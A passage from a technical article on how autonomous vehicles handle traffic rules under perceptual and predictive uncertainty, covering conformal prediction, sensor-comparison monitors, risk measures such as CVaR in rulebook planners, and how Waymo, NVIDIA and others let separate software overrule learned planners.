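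A 22% chance of accelerating towards a probable obstacle is still far too high for a road. Partly for this reason, Yang and colleagues also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. In their experiments, agents trained with both the shield and the penalty behaved more safely and earned more reward than agents trained with other shields.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps a threshold but applies it later, to the probability of hitting a pedestrian. In a simulated car park, a shield replaces the car's command when that probability exceeds a limit that depends on the situation. A possible pedestrian with a probability of 0.30 can then stop the car if it is just in front of the bumper, but has no effect if it is at the far end of the car park. Someone still has to decide how much danger to accept, using a risk measure.

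Probabilities are also useful before the drive. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely an emergency braking system is to prevent a collision, given how often its detector fails. They use a range for the failure rate because any test set is finite. If a detector finds 90 of 100 test obstacles, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 82% and 95%. They prove that, with high probability, their method doesn't overstate the system's safety. In tests with the YOLO11 detector in CARLA, their estimates were conservative as intended, unlike those from simpler methods.

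### Sets of possible labels

Another remedy is to let perception give several possible labels for an object. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the set so that it contains the correct label at a stated rate, such as 90%:

1. Engineers collect labelled objects that the detector did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the correct label.
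3. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because $(99 + 1) \times 0.90 = 90$. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new object, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

If the detector gives an object probabilities of 0.60 for signpost, 0.30 for pedestrian and 0.10 for cyclist, the set is {signpost, pedestrian}. A rule that makes the car yield whenever the set contains "pedestrian" then applies, although the most likely label is "signpost".

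The 90% coverage is an average. According to *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), it depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration data. Even then, coverage could be 95% by day and 45% at night if one image in ten is taken at night. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the figure describes the procedure, not any single prediction. If engineers adapt the method to return just one label, it can assign very high confidence to an object unlike anything in its data. Neither version can label an object that the detector misses.

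Large prediction sets also cause trouble, because a car that treats every signpost as a possible pedestrian will make little progress. *Conformal Prediction for Semantically-Aware Autonomous Perception in Urban Environments* (Doula, Güdelhöfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets, that uses symbolic knowledge to make the sets smaller. The method labels what each road user is, where it is and what it is doing. According to Manas and colleagues, it starts with one of these tasks and uses a knowledge graph to refine the sets for the others. For example, if an object can only be a car or a bus, the graph could rule out "walking".

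On two sets of driving recordings, this method reduced uncertainty by up to 80% compared with other conformal methods and made the labels up to 30% more consistent with each other, while keeping the guaranteed coverage. Both figures are best-case results for labelling and don't show whether the car drives better.

The planner also has to allow for the correct label being outside the set. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) tested decision rules on driving images, with hazards that could be ahead, to the left or to the right. One rule prepared only for the worst case inside the set, and its losses began to rise once the permitted miss rate passed about 3%. Losses stayed stable under a rule that also allowed for the set missing the correct label.

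### Comparing sensors

A monitor can look for perception errors without knowing the truth by comparing outputs that should agree. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tried this in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Their monitor compared the objects reported by camera, lidar, radar and the module that combines them, two outputs at a time, within the area both covered. A test failed if the number of objects differed, if a matched object's two positions were at least 2.5 metres apart, or if its classes differed.

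A failed test shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. To identify the faults, the monitor combined the results of all the tests with learned estimates of how often each part fails. Across ten types of scenario, including an overturned lorry and a hidden pedestrian, this version found about 67% of the actual faults, and 85% of those it reported were real. It correctly judged whether a fault was present in about 93% of possible cases, but that figure is inflated because most possible faults are absent at any moment. Attributing failures to the sensor that engineers considered least reliable was almost as accurate overall, at 92%.

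In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. But the deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped for a few metres. It returned when the deer came back into the radar's view.

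In ten repetitions in different light and weather, the monitor gave an average of 7.54 seconds' warning and raised no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would take into account that an animal is unlikely to vanish. Suchan and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning for hidden cyclists.

Buerkle and colleagues use a separate path from sensor to monitor. Their monitor applies simple geometry to raw lidar points. A point well above the road surface, but low enough for the car to hit, probably belongs to an obstacle. Neural networks help with unclear points, but they can't remove a point that the geometry has marked as a clear obstacle. The monitor doesn't need to identify the obstacle, so it can find an unfamiliar one as easily as a car. However, the lidar must receive a reflection from the obstacle. In one dataset, more than 99.8% of relevant objects had more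 than two lidar points.

### Braking for things that aren't there

Buerkle and colleagues report that their monitor misses fewer than 0.2% and raises false alarms in fewer than 2% of cases. Even 2% could be too many. If 2% of updates triggered a false alarm, a system updating ten times a second would raise one about every five seconds. A car that braked each time would be unpleasant to ride in and might be hit from behind.

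Waiting for confirmation removes many phantom objects. Taş and Stiller note in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) that these typically disappear within half a second. But a car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time. If a real object is 14 metres away, the car can stop by braking immediately at 5.1 m/s², but after the wait it would need 9 m/s², which exceeds the 8 m/s² limit used earlier.

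Taş and Stiller propose a hand-written planner that reacts in proportion to the probability that an object is real. It prepares one plan that ignores the object and one that treats it as real. Both begin with the same short stretch of driving, which the planner chooses by weighting the costs of the two plans. Suppose the object is 40 metres away and has a 0.30 probability of being real. Stopping for it would require braking at 1.8 m/s², and a simple weighting gives $0.30 \times 1.8 \approx 0.5$ m/s² for now. If the object is confirmed as real half a second later, the car needs to brake at only 2.0 m/s² to stop in time.

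Whatever the probability, the car must be able to stop before reaching the object by braking fully. At 10 metres it has no room to wait, so it brakes hard even for an unlikely object. The paper describes the method but doesn't test it.

A monitor can also restrict when the car relies on its perception. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to detector errors. An engineer can check a rule against test data, for instance that the detector is reliable on a clear city street in daylight. Salvi and colleagues report a better balance between preventing hazards and keeping the car running than other monitors achieved on their data.

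### Do end-to-end systems avoid the problem?

Supporters of end-to-end systems argue that the problem starts with the threshold. An end-to-end network passes graded values from its cameras to its trajectory, so weak evidence of a pedestrian can slow the car a little without any module deciding whether the pedestrian exists. This is an advantage over passing on a list of facts treated as certain. However, training can also teach a network to ignore weak evidence, which has the same effect as a threshold even though no one set it.

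The graded values may not be good estimates either. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that the scores of image networks tend to be overconfident, sometimes close to 1 even for ambiguous inputs. In a modular system, engineers can check whether 30% of the objects scored at 0.30 are real. An end-to-end network may have no such score to check unless engineers train it to output one.

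Modular systems can also keep graded information. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by giving the same planner predictions from two closely related networks, HAICU and Trajectron++. Only HAICU can use the probabilities of an object's possible classes. In closed-loop nuPlan tests with 8-second plans, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU, 0.55 with Trajectron++, and 0.72 with predictions that assumed everyone keeps their current velocity.

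The result is weaker evidence for passing on class probabilities than it appears. nuPlan doesn't supply them, so HAICU had none to use during the test. Shah and colleagues attribute its lead to better estimates of uncertainty. HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate, but it gave more probability to what the other road users actually did. On a standard measure of calibration, though, the two networks tied. In a further test, multiplying HAICU's stated uncertainty by five lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.64, so the size of that uncertainty clearly mattered to the planner.

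### When the facts are right and a rule is missing

These remedies all deal with doubt about the scene, but the rules can be incomplete even when perception is perfect. Suppose a police officer waves the car through a red light, and the car's rules leave out police signals, as Maierhofer and colleagues' intersection rules do. Perception is 99% sure of the red light and equally sure of the officer. A probabilistic logic program concludes with a probability of 0.99 that the car must stop. This number covers only the doubt about the light, because the program treats its rules as certain. No monitor raises an alarm, because the label sets are correct and the sensors agree.

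*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) similarly separates two sources of uncertainty within perception. Distance, darkness and obstructions limit what the sensors can detect in a scene, and a better sensor may help. Other uncertainty comes from the concepts themselves. The paper defines a pedestrian as a person within the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, so people may disagree about whether someone on a skateboard is a pedestrian. If the people who label the training data disagree, the detector learns an inconsistent concept, and a rule about pedestrians inherits that inconsistency.

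Czarnecki and Salay consider extensive testing and data collection on real roads necessary for finding situations that nobody foresaw. They also describe software that flags inputs unlike the training data. Such software might flag a flooded crossing, but it would be less likely to flag the police officer if the training data contained many officers and red lights, because nothing in the image would be unusual even though the rule was missing.

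## How can a planner apply rules when it is unsure what will happen?

A planner has to choose a trajectory before it knows what other road users will do. A pedestrian on the pavement may stay there or step out, and the road behind a building may be empty or not. One trajectory can therefore lead to several outcomes, some of which break a rule and some of which don't. The planner needs a policy for judging them together, and there are three main ones:

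- **Assume the worst case.** The trajectory must obey the rule whatever happens, within stated limits on what others can do.
- **Limit the probability of a violation.** The trajectory may break the rule in, say, at most one case in 1,000.
- **Limit a risk measure.** The planner combines the possible violations and their probabilities into one number, which can reflect severity as well as frequency, and compares it with a threshold.

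### The worst case at a blind corner

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a road, and a building blocks its view beyond 30 metres. It has to travel 8 metres to clear the junction, which takes about 2.8 seconds when accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s². A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 39 metres in that time, so a car just out of sight could arrive while the ego vehicle is still crossing. Under the worst-case policy, the ego vehicle stays where it is. Waiting doesn't help, because another car could always be just out of sight, however long the road has looked empty.

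Roboticists call it the freezing robot problem when a planner judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to milder forms of overcaution, such as a self-driving car creeping across a junction.

Whether the self-driving car freezes depends on what the planner treats as possible. If the planner assumes that hidden cars keep to a limit of 30 km/h, a hidden car covers less than 24 metres in 2.8 seconds and the self-driving car can go, but the crossing is then safe only if nobody is speeding.

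Parked vehicles cause the same difficulty. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, calculated how fast a car may drive past one if a pedestrian could step out from behind it. If the pedestrian could reach the lane before the car has passed, the car must be able to stop within the distance $\Delta s$ to the point where they would meet. With a reaction time $t_R$ and a braking rate $a$, its speed must stay below

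$$v = \sqrt{t_R^2a^2 + 2a\,\Delta s} - t_R a$$

The paper's example values are a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 6.5 m/s² and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s. With these values, the formula limits the car's speed to 10.9 m/s when the meeting point is 20 metres away, 3.9 m/s at 5 metres and 0.9 m/s at 1 metre.

They simulated a car passing three large camper vans in a narrow street, with only 33 centimetres to spare and a posted limit of 30 km/h:

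| Assumptions about hidden pedestrians | Lowest calculated limit | Average speed past the vans | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Example values | 0.46 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme values | 0.0064 m/s | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

The extreme values combine very slow reactions, black ice and pedestrians who sprint. At 0.0064 m/s, a car moves 38 centimetres in a minute. The milder values already slow the car to less than walking pace, but some collisions remain unavoidable because a child may run faster than 1.6 m/s or jump out of one of the parked vehicles. Leaving more space to the side reduces the problem considerably, but oncoming traffic often prevents it.

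Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model avoids such speeds by limiting the worst case to behaviour it defines as reasonable. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car will hit them, but the car isn't responsible under the model.

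### Slowing down before the danger appears

A worst-case planner can be much less disruptive if it prepares early. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) describes planners that choose movements partly to reveal hidden areas. At the blind corner, the car might edge forward to see further along the road.

The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) instead builds a tree of possible speed profiles and keeps only the branches that pass two tests. A branch must avoid collisions in the expected future, in which nobody emerges from hiding. At the end of each segment, the car must also still be able to brake to a stop without hitting anyone who could be hidden. The planner then picks the remaining branch that is smoothest and closest to the desired speed in the expected future.

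In a simulation, a car approached a crest at 14 m/s, where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², a car can stop within 15 metres only at about 11.3 m/s or less. A planner that ignored the hidden area couldn't stop for a stationary car behind the crest. Adding a separate safety check prevented the collision, but the car braked hard at the crest even when the road beyond was empty, and then accelerated sharply. The new planner slowed the car early, so it needed no emergency braking on the empty road and could still stop for the hidden car.

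This is one simulated scene on a single lane. The guarantee assumes that the car detects everything within its view and that hidden vehicles stay within set limits on speed and acceleration. Hidden road users are a practical problem, though. Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions Waymo reported in 2023 and 2024, in which a bus, a lorry and an SUV hid the other road user until shortly before impact.

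Other planners estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets the car's speed limit based on the estimated risk from hidden road users. The car took 1.48 times as long to cross a junction as it did when hidden road users were ignored, but its average collision rate fell by a factor of up to 6.14. Some collisions still happened, and planners that use probabilities generally don't guarantee safety.

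### From outcomes to one number

Let $C$ be the uncertain amount by which the car breaks a rule, such as how many metres it overshoots a stop line. Each of four measures turns the possible values of $C$ into one number.

The expected value is the average of the possible costs $c_i$, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

The worst case is simply the highest possible cost.

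Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost $d$ that $C$ stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{d : P(C \le d) \ge \alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is, roughly, the average cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\beta\left\{\beta + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\beta,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}$$

The minimum occurs when $\beta$ equals the value at risk, so CVaR is the value at risk plus a term for how much worse the outcomes beyond it are.

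Suppose a car stops before the line in 90 of 100 equally likely cases, overshoots by 1 metre in eight and by 5 metres in two. With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR averages the five worst cases: $(5+5+1+1+1)/5 = 2.6$ metres. The last column shows what changes if the two worst overshoots are 20 metres, which takes the car into the junction:

| Measure | Worst overshoot 5 m | Worst overshoot 20 m |
|---|---|---|
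| Expected value | 0.18 m | 0.48 m |
| VaR at 0.95 | 1 m | 1 m |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 2.6 m | 8.6 m |
| Worst case | 5 m | 20 m |

VaR doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond it are. A chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation, has the same weakness. It requires $P(C > 0) \le \delta$, which is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\delta}(C) \le 0$. Both versions of the car satisfy a 10% limit, since each overshoots in exactly 10 cases out of 100.

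### Adding risk to a rulebook

The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues rank outcomes that have already happened. To rank plans, Wongpiromsarn gives each rule $r$ a risk measure $\rho$ and a threshold $\gamma$. The cost of a trajectory $\tau$ under the rule is then the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}$$

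Here $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation from driving $\tau$. The rules keep their original order of importance, and each rule can have its own measure. For example, an engineer might use the worst case for collisions and the expected value for comfort.

All trajectories below a rule's threshold count as equally good under that rule, so the planner can use lower-ranked rules to choose between them, as it can when it sorts violations into bands.

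The probabilities can also depend on the trajectory. This matters when people react to the car, as in Wongpiromsarn's main example.

### Four ways to pass a group of pedestrians

A self-driving car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and a group of pedestrians is walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The car can hold its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake hard at 4.5 m/s², or hold its speed and move 1 metre sideways. Slowing down may lead a pedestrian to think that the car is giving way. The table shows when someone enters the road:

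| Scenario | Probability | Hold speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Move aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0.98 | No | No | No | No |
| Someone enters whatever the car does | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone enters if the car slows at all | 0.009 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone enters if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² | 0.01 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total probability that someone enters | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

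Four rules apply. Avoiding pedestrians ranks highest and lane keeping next. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, and neither outranks the other.

| Rule and measure of violation | Hold speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Move aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid pedestrians: collision speed squared, if someone enters | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep to the lane: metres of deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
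| Keep traffic moving: speed limit minus lowest speed, in m/s | 0 | 1.77 | 15 | 0 |
| Comfort: deceleration beyond 1 m/s², squared | 0 | 0 | 12.25 | 0 |

Gentle slowing only reduces the car's speed from 15 m/s to 13.2 m/s in the 25 metres before it reaches the pedestrians, because the squared speed falls from 225 to $225 - 2 \times 1 \times 25 = 175$. Hard braking stops the car just in time, and moving aside leaves enough room for someone who steps out.

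Combining the two tables gives the collision risk:

| Measure of collision risk | Hold speed | Slow gently | Brake hard | Move aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR | 0 for α up to 0.999, then 225 | 0 for α up to 0.99, then 175 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | 0.225/(1 − α) for α up to 0.999, then 225 | 1.75/(1 − α) for α up to 0.99, then 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |

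Slowing gently is nearly eight times as bad as holding speed by expected value, because it makes a collision ten times as likely and only slightly less severe. It is better in a worst-case comparison, which takes into account how severe the collision would be but not how likely it is.

The best choice then depends on the threshold for collision risk. In this table, the thresholds for the other rules are zero:

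| Measure | Collision threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.999 | 0 | Hold speed |
| Expected value | Below 0.225 | Brake hard |
| Expected value | 0.225 or more | Hold speed |
| Worst case | Below 175 | Brake hard |
| Worst case | From 175 to just below 225 | Slow gently |
| Worst case | 225 or more | Hold speed |

The VaR row is equivalent to a chance constraint that allows a collision probability of up to 0.001. If the lane-keeping threshold rises to 1 metre, moving aside stays within every rule's threshold. It then becomes the best choice wherever hard braking or gentle slowing was best, and ties with holding speed wherever holding speed was best.

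For the planner to choose gentle slowing, the threshold must therefore be at least 175 and below 225, and lane keeping must still be strict. The risk measure can be the worst case or VaR at a level above 0.999. CVaR also works at levels above about 0.9987, but the threshold must then be below the CVaR of holding speed, which can be less than 225. Under the expected value, gentle slowing can never rank above holding speed.

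The values 175 and 225 correspond to 48 and 54 km/h. Under the worst-case measure, gentle slowing is the better choice only if someone decides that hitting a pedestrian is acceptable at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h, a distinction that a regulator is unlikely to defend.

The example also leaves out replanning and oncoming traffic, which would both matter on a street. Each trajectory is fixed, so a car that holds its speed doesn't brake even after someone steps out. A planner that updates its trajectory ten times a second could respond, at least if the person stepped out early enough. Without oncoming traffic, moving aside looks harmless. Wongpiromsarn took the idea for the example from a crash in Romania, where a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

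### Preventing circular preferences

Wongpiromsarn proves that a rulebook with risk measures and thresholds is still a rulebook, so its ranking of trajectories is a preorder. This means that preferences can't run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, which would leave the planner with no best option among the three.

Similar methods can easily produce circular preferences. Suppose a planner prefers the less risky of two trajectories, unless their collision risks differ by less than 0.1, in which case it prefers the faster one. Trajectories A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.08 and 0.16, and C is the fastest and A the slowest. The planner prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair differs in risk by only 0.08. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by 0.16. Counting only each trajectory's risk above a fixed threshold of 0.1 avoids the circle. A and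 B then have no excess risk and C has an excess of 0.06, so the planner chooses B, which is faster than A.

An engineer can always give a reason for the planner's choice of trajectory. If another trajectory does better on some rule, the chosen one must do better in at least one possible scenario on a rule that is not less important. This requires only that the risk measure not rank a trajectory as riskier than another if its cost is never higher. All four measures meet this condition.

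In this formalism, a trajectory is safe if no rule's risk exceeds its threshold, and every safe trajectory is also optimal. In the pedestrian example, holding speed is "safe" in this sense under the 0.001 chance constraint, although the car could hit someone at 54 km/h.

The proofs take the probabilities as given, and changing them can change the ranking. In the example, the chance that gentle slowing invites someone to cross is 0.9%. If it were below about 0.03%, gentle slowing would have a lower expected collision cost than holding speed. Such small probabilities are hard to measure. Even if 3,000 cars slowed this way and nobody stepped out, the true chance could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%.

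Perception errors add to the uncertainty, since the planner may be wrong about who is on the pavement. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by training a detector to avoid the errors that lead a simulated car to break rules.

### Finding the best trajectory in time

With four trajectories, a planner can calculate the risk of each and compare them. Wongpiromsarn expects this to be the main use, with several planners, rule-based or learned, each proposing a few candidates.

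Searching through all possible trajectories is harder. Existing algorithms for rulebooks build a long trajectory from short pieces, which works if the violation of the whole is the sum of the violations of its parts. That excludes a rule about the closest approach to another car, for example, because the closest approach of the whole trajectory is the minimum over its parts. The algorithms also need the expected value as the risk measure, because the expected violations of the pieces add up. Measures based on the worst 5% of cases don't add up this way, since the worst cases for one piece may not be the worst for the next.

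Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, offers an algorithm that works with any of the measures:

1. It divides the range of possible trajectories into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each.
2. From a limit on how fast the risk can change, it works out the lowest and highest risk possible anywhere in the box.
3. It discards boxes that can't contain the best trajectory under the current rule, and splits the widest of those that remain uncertain.
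4. It moves down the list of rules, keeping only what the higher rules allow.

The algorithm can stop at any time and return the best trajectory found, with a bound on how far from optimal it may be.

In a simulated motorway merge, the self-driving car had to fit between two cars whose drivers might react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The rules, in order, concerned collisions, forcing the rear car to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The first three used conditional value at risk (CVaR). The initial trajectory exceeded the limit on the rear car's braking by 0.28 m/s². The algorithm found a trajectory that met the thresholds for the first three rules and reduced the excess discomfort from 0.60 to 0.40. It did so within 22 milliseconds, and 50 were allowed.

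That budget doesn't include calculating the risks, which most likely takes most of the computation. The algorithm used about 370 risk values per run, and each value for the top three rules required simulating 200 possible responses from the other drivers. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces this simulation in practice. But the bounds assume exact risk values, and accounting for errors from a network or a limited sample is left to future work. The limits on how fast risk can change were also estimated from samples and then increased by a safety factor, so the bounds in this experiment are not strictly guaranteed.

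The thresholds in the merge are looser than the rules' names suggest. The three-second rule allowed an average shortfall of 2 seconds in the worst tenth of cases, which leaves an average gap of about 1 second. The collision rule measured how far the two cars would overlap, and allowed an average of 1.5 centimetres in the worst 5% of cases. With 200 samples, the worst 5% is ten cases, so a trajectory with a 15-centimetre overlap in one sample and no collisions in the others would pass.

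### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Wongpiromsarn suggests designers could start from a regulator's rulebook and add a risk measure and a threshold to each rule. But in the pedestrian example, the same four rules in the same order can lead to any of the four manoeuvres, so a regulator that fixed only the rules and their order would leave the decision to whoever chose the thresholds.

A threshold that looks strict for one car can also allow a lot of harm across a fleet. In the example, holding speed meets a limit of one collision in 1,000 encounters. A fleet that held speed past a million such groups would hit about 1,000 people.

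Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not make these decisions alone, because they amount to deciding which collisions a car need not avoid. A human driver makes that judgement for one car and answers for it after a crash, while a developer makes it for every car in the fleet. Current law gives developers little guidance. A 2022 EU regulation requires "risk minimising behaviour" around hidden pedestrians but does not specify how slowly the car must drive. It also requires the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle, which Graubohm and colleagues consider physically impossible in some cases.

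Wongpiromsarn proposes learning thresholds from expert drivers or from safety records. This would give developers a starting point, but people disagree about how a car should drive. As with following distances, thresholds learned from drivers also reproduce their habits. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even careful drivers rarely slow down much for a child who might be behind a parked car. They suggest changing the streets so that nobody can step from a hidden space directly into a lane, if the public wants less risk without very slow traffic.

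## Where do companies put rules in cars on public roads?

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, and NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, both describe a learned planner that separate software can overrule. Neither description gives the rules in detail. The most specific evidence about how rules work in these cars comes from recall reports and from investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

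### Waymo's check on every trajectory

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company prefers a few large learned models. The industry used to build a separate module for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or noticing that a light has turned green. Waymo argues that nobody can maintain such a collection at scale. The company now uses training data instead of what it calls "brittle human priors" to determine what matters in a scene.

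Detailed maps give the car information about what to expect before its sensors take in the scene. Waymo treats the map as one more input alongside cameras, lidar and radar, which leaves computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. In principle, this reduces the harm from an outdated map because sensor data can outweigh it. In its account of its maps, Waymo doesn't explain how the software resolves conflicts between map and sensor data.

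Waymo rejects a purely end-to-end design because the decisions of such a design are hard to trace. A separate system in the car therefore checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this system a "hard backstop" against trajectories that break a limit or risk a collision.

Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so its rules may not be purely hand-written. Some limits need no learning. For example, a car's speed and brakes determine whether it can stop within 30 metres. Deciding whether a bus is letting children off requires interpretation, and a learned model may be making that judgement. If so, the backstop is hard only in the sense that the car must obey the model's judgement, which can still be wrong.

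In its description of the layer, Waymo doesn't list the traffic laws covered or say whether they are represented as formulas, training examples or text. It also doesn't say whether the layer has its own perception or uses the planner's list of objects, along with any gaps in that list. Waymo gives no figure for how often the layer rejects a trajectory, and doesn't describe what the car does after a rejection.

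Another of the company's learned systems, the Waymo Critic, searches road and simulation data for bad driving, including traffic violations. It analyses driving that has already happened, so it can improve a later software release but can't stop a car at a red light.

### NVIDIA's two planners

NVIDIA's design includes a second source of plans. In its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end system does the core driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel, according to NVIDIA's announcement. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows an end-to-end model, a modular system with perception, prediction and planning, and a set of safety guardrails. In the diagram, control receives either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

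NVIDIA has described the choice between the plans in two ways. In early 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" falls back to the simpler system when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). In September, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told a conference in Japan that both systems generate trajectories and an arbitration layer evaluates them and selects one. The source for his talk is a sponsored report of the event, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

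The two descriptions may refer to the same mechanism, but the difference matters at a red light. Choosing by confidence works only if the learned planner's confidence is low when it is wrong. A planner that misclassifies the light as green may do so with full confidence, and the evaluator would then let the car drive on. An arbiter that compares trajectories doesn't depend on that confidence. It could choose the classical system's trajectory, which stops, over the learned planner's, which crosses the line, provided the classical system had classified the light correctly.

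Always choosing the more cautious trajectory would be a poor policy because the car would brake for every phantom obstacle that either system detected. NVIDIA's announcement and brief don't give the criteria for choosing between trajectories. Unlike a check that can only reject a plan, NVIDIA's design already has a replacement ready, which is a practical advantage.

NVIDIA is more specific than Waymo about what kind of software does the checking. In its June 2026 description of Halos OS, the safety software for these cars, NVIDIA calls the guardrails "deterministic, rule-based functions". Its examples include automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and collision warning. These functions help prevent crashes, but they don't enforce the whole traffic code. Emergency braking wouldn't stop a car from running a red light at an empty junction, because there is nothing to hit. A rule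 about the light would have to be somewhere else, probably in the classical planner.

NVIDIA announced its largest learned planner, the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026. Cragun said that NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion parameters for use in vehicles. Test results for the large model may not hold for the small one, which is another reason to check the trajectory from outside the model.

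### Who or what can overrule the planner?

In a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver can override the software. Tesla classifies FSD as level 2, which means a person has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. The software may contain its own checks, but NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) notes that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla's Robotaxis operate without a driver, so any override has to come from software or remote staff.

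Mobileye has published a much more exact rule than Waymo or NVIDIA has. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula makes a car brake when it is following too closely. But the 2017 paper is a proposal, so it isn't evidence of how Mobileye's current products apply the formula.

Turing, a Japanese developer, builds caution into the learned model itself. Its test minivans use one network to turn images from seven cameras into a path and control commands. At the September conference, Turing's chief technology officer, Yu Yamaguchi, described adding logic to the model to infer what might be hidden in the cameras' blind spots.

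| System | What can overrule the learned planner | What the company has published about the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A separate AI-based layer in the car | Physical limits and traffic law, without the rules themselves |
| NVIDIA, in the Mercedes CLA | An arbiter that can choose the classical plan, and the human driver | Low confidence, or a comparison of trajectories |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) | The human driver | The driver must stay attentive and intervene |
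| Mobileye's RSS proposal | A rule that makes the car brake | The full formula |
| Turing's test cars | The conference report mentions nothing separate | – |

At the same conference, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that hybrid systems had become mainstream, using rules for safety constraints and end-to-end AI to judge situations. The event report gives no figures to support his claim, but it fits what Waymo and NVIDIA describe.

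### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past while the red lights were still flashing. In the ontology example, a single rule made the car stop for a boarding bus. Waymo had also given its cars a competing requirement not to block priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and therefore needing to move off. The requirement not to block priority vehicles predated this release but had not caused the problem before.

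A wrong prediction therefore triggered the duty to get out of the way, which took priority over the duty to stay put. The cause was not a missing rule or a failure to detect the bus. Waymo's remedy reverses the priority. In a rulebook, engineers would do this by ranking one rule above the other, and that order would hold however often the prediction was wrong.

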